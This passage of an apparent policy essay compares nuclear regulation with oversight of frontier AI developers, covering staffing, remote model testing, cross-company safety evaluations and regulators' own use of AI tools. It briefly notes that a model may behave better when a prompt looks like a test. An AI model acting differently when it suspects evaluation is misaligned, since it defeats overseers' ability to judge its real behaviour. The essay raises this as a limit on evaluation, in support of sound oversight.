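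A frontier AI regulator would have few companies to oversee. In mid-2026 the NRC had 2,477 staff and 95 operating reactors to regulate, or about 26 people per reactor, although many of them work on other things. At 26 people per developer, regulating five developers would take 130 people, not many more than UK AISI already employs. But a regulator with only five companies can't risk falling out with any of them, particularly if it relies on their cooperation to see their models.

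**Remote tests on the real product.** The NRC needs its computer codes because it cannot test a meltdown on a working reactor. Evaluators can attack an actual AI model thousands of times without hurting anyone, from another country if necessary. This partly makes up for the lack of a theory. But the results apply only to the version tested, and a model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. Remote access also reveals little about how the developer uses a model internally before release, which embedded evaluators could observe.

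Utilities in different regions gained little from exposing each other's faults, but AI developers compete for the same customers and so have a reason to look for them. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models, and Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with simulated misuse. Both companies had agreed to the exercise, though, and each chose what to publish about the other. Rivals can also have a common interest in weak rules. The antitrust protection that OpenAI has lobbied for would let developers share warnings about dangerous behaviour more freely, but it could also make it easier for them to agree on what to tell a regulator.

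AI tools could help a small regulator read far more than its staff could manage alone. Tran and three colleagues used Google's Gemini to extract the citations from 2,664 comments, and Anthropic's Claude to classify sources that simpler methods could not. The NRC's research office also uses AI in its models of how reactor parts behave. At an agency that has lost a sixth of its staff, such tools could replace some of the missing hours, but not the judgement of the reviewers who left.

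A regulator that relied on these tools would depend on the developers in a new way, because a company could raise the price, change the model without notice or withdraw it during a dispute. Using a developer's model to judge that developer's own safety case would also be awkward, because a flaw in the model could hide the same flaw in the documents. Officials could reduce these risks by using a rival's model, or one they can run on their own computers, but they would still have to check the output. Tran and colleagues accepted Claude's answer only when it reported high confidence, which was about half the time, and classified the rest by hand. When they checked 623 of the accepted answers, 620 were right. They could check them only because they were able to do the classification themselves.
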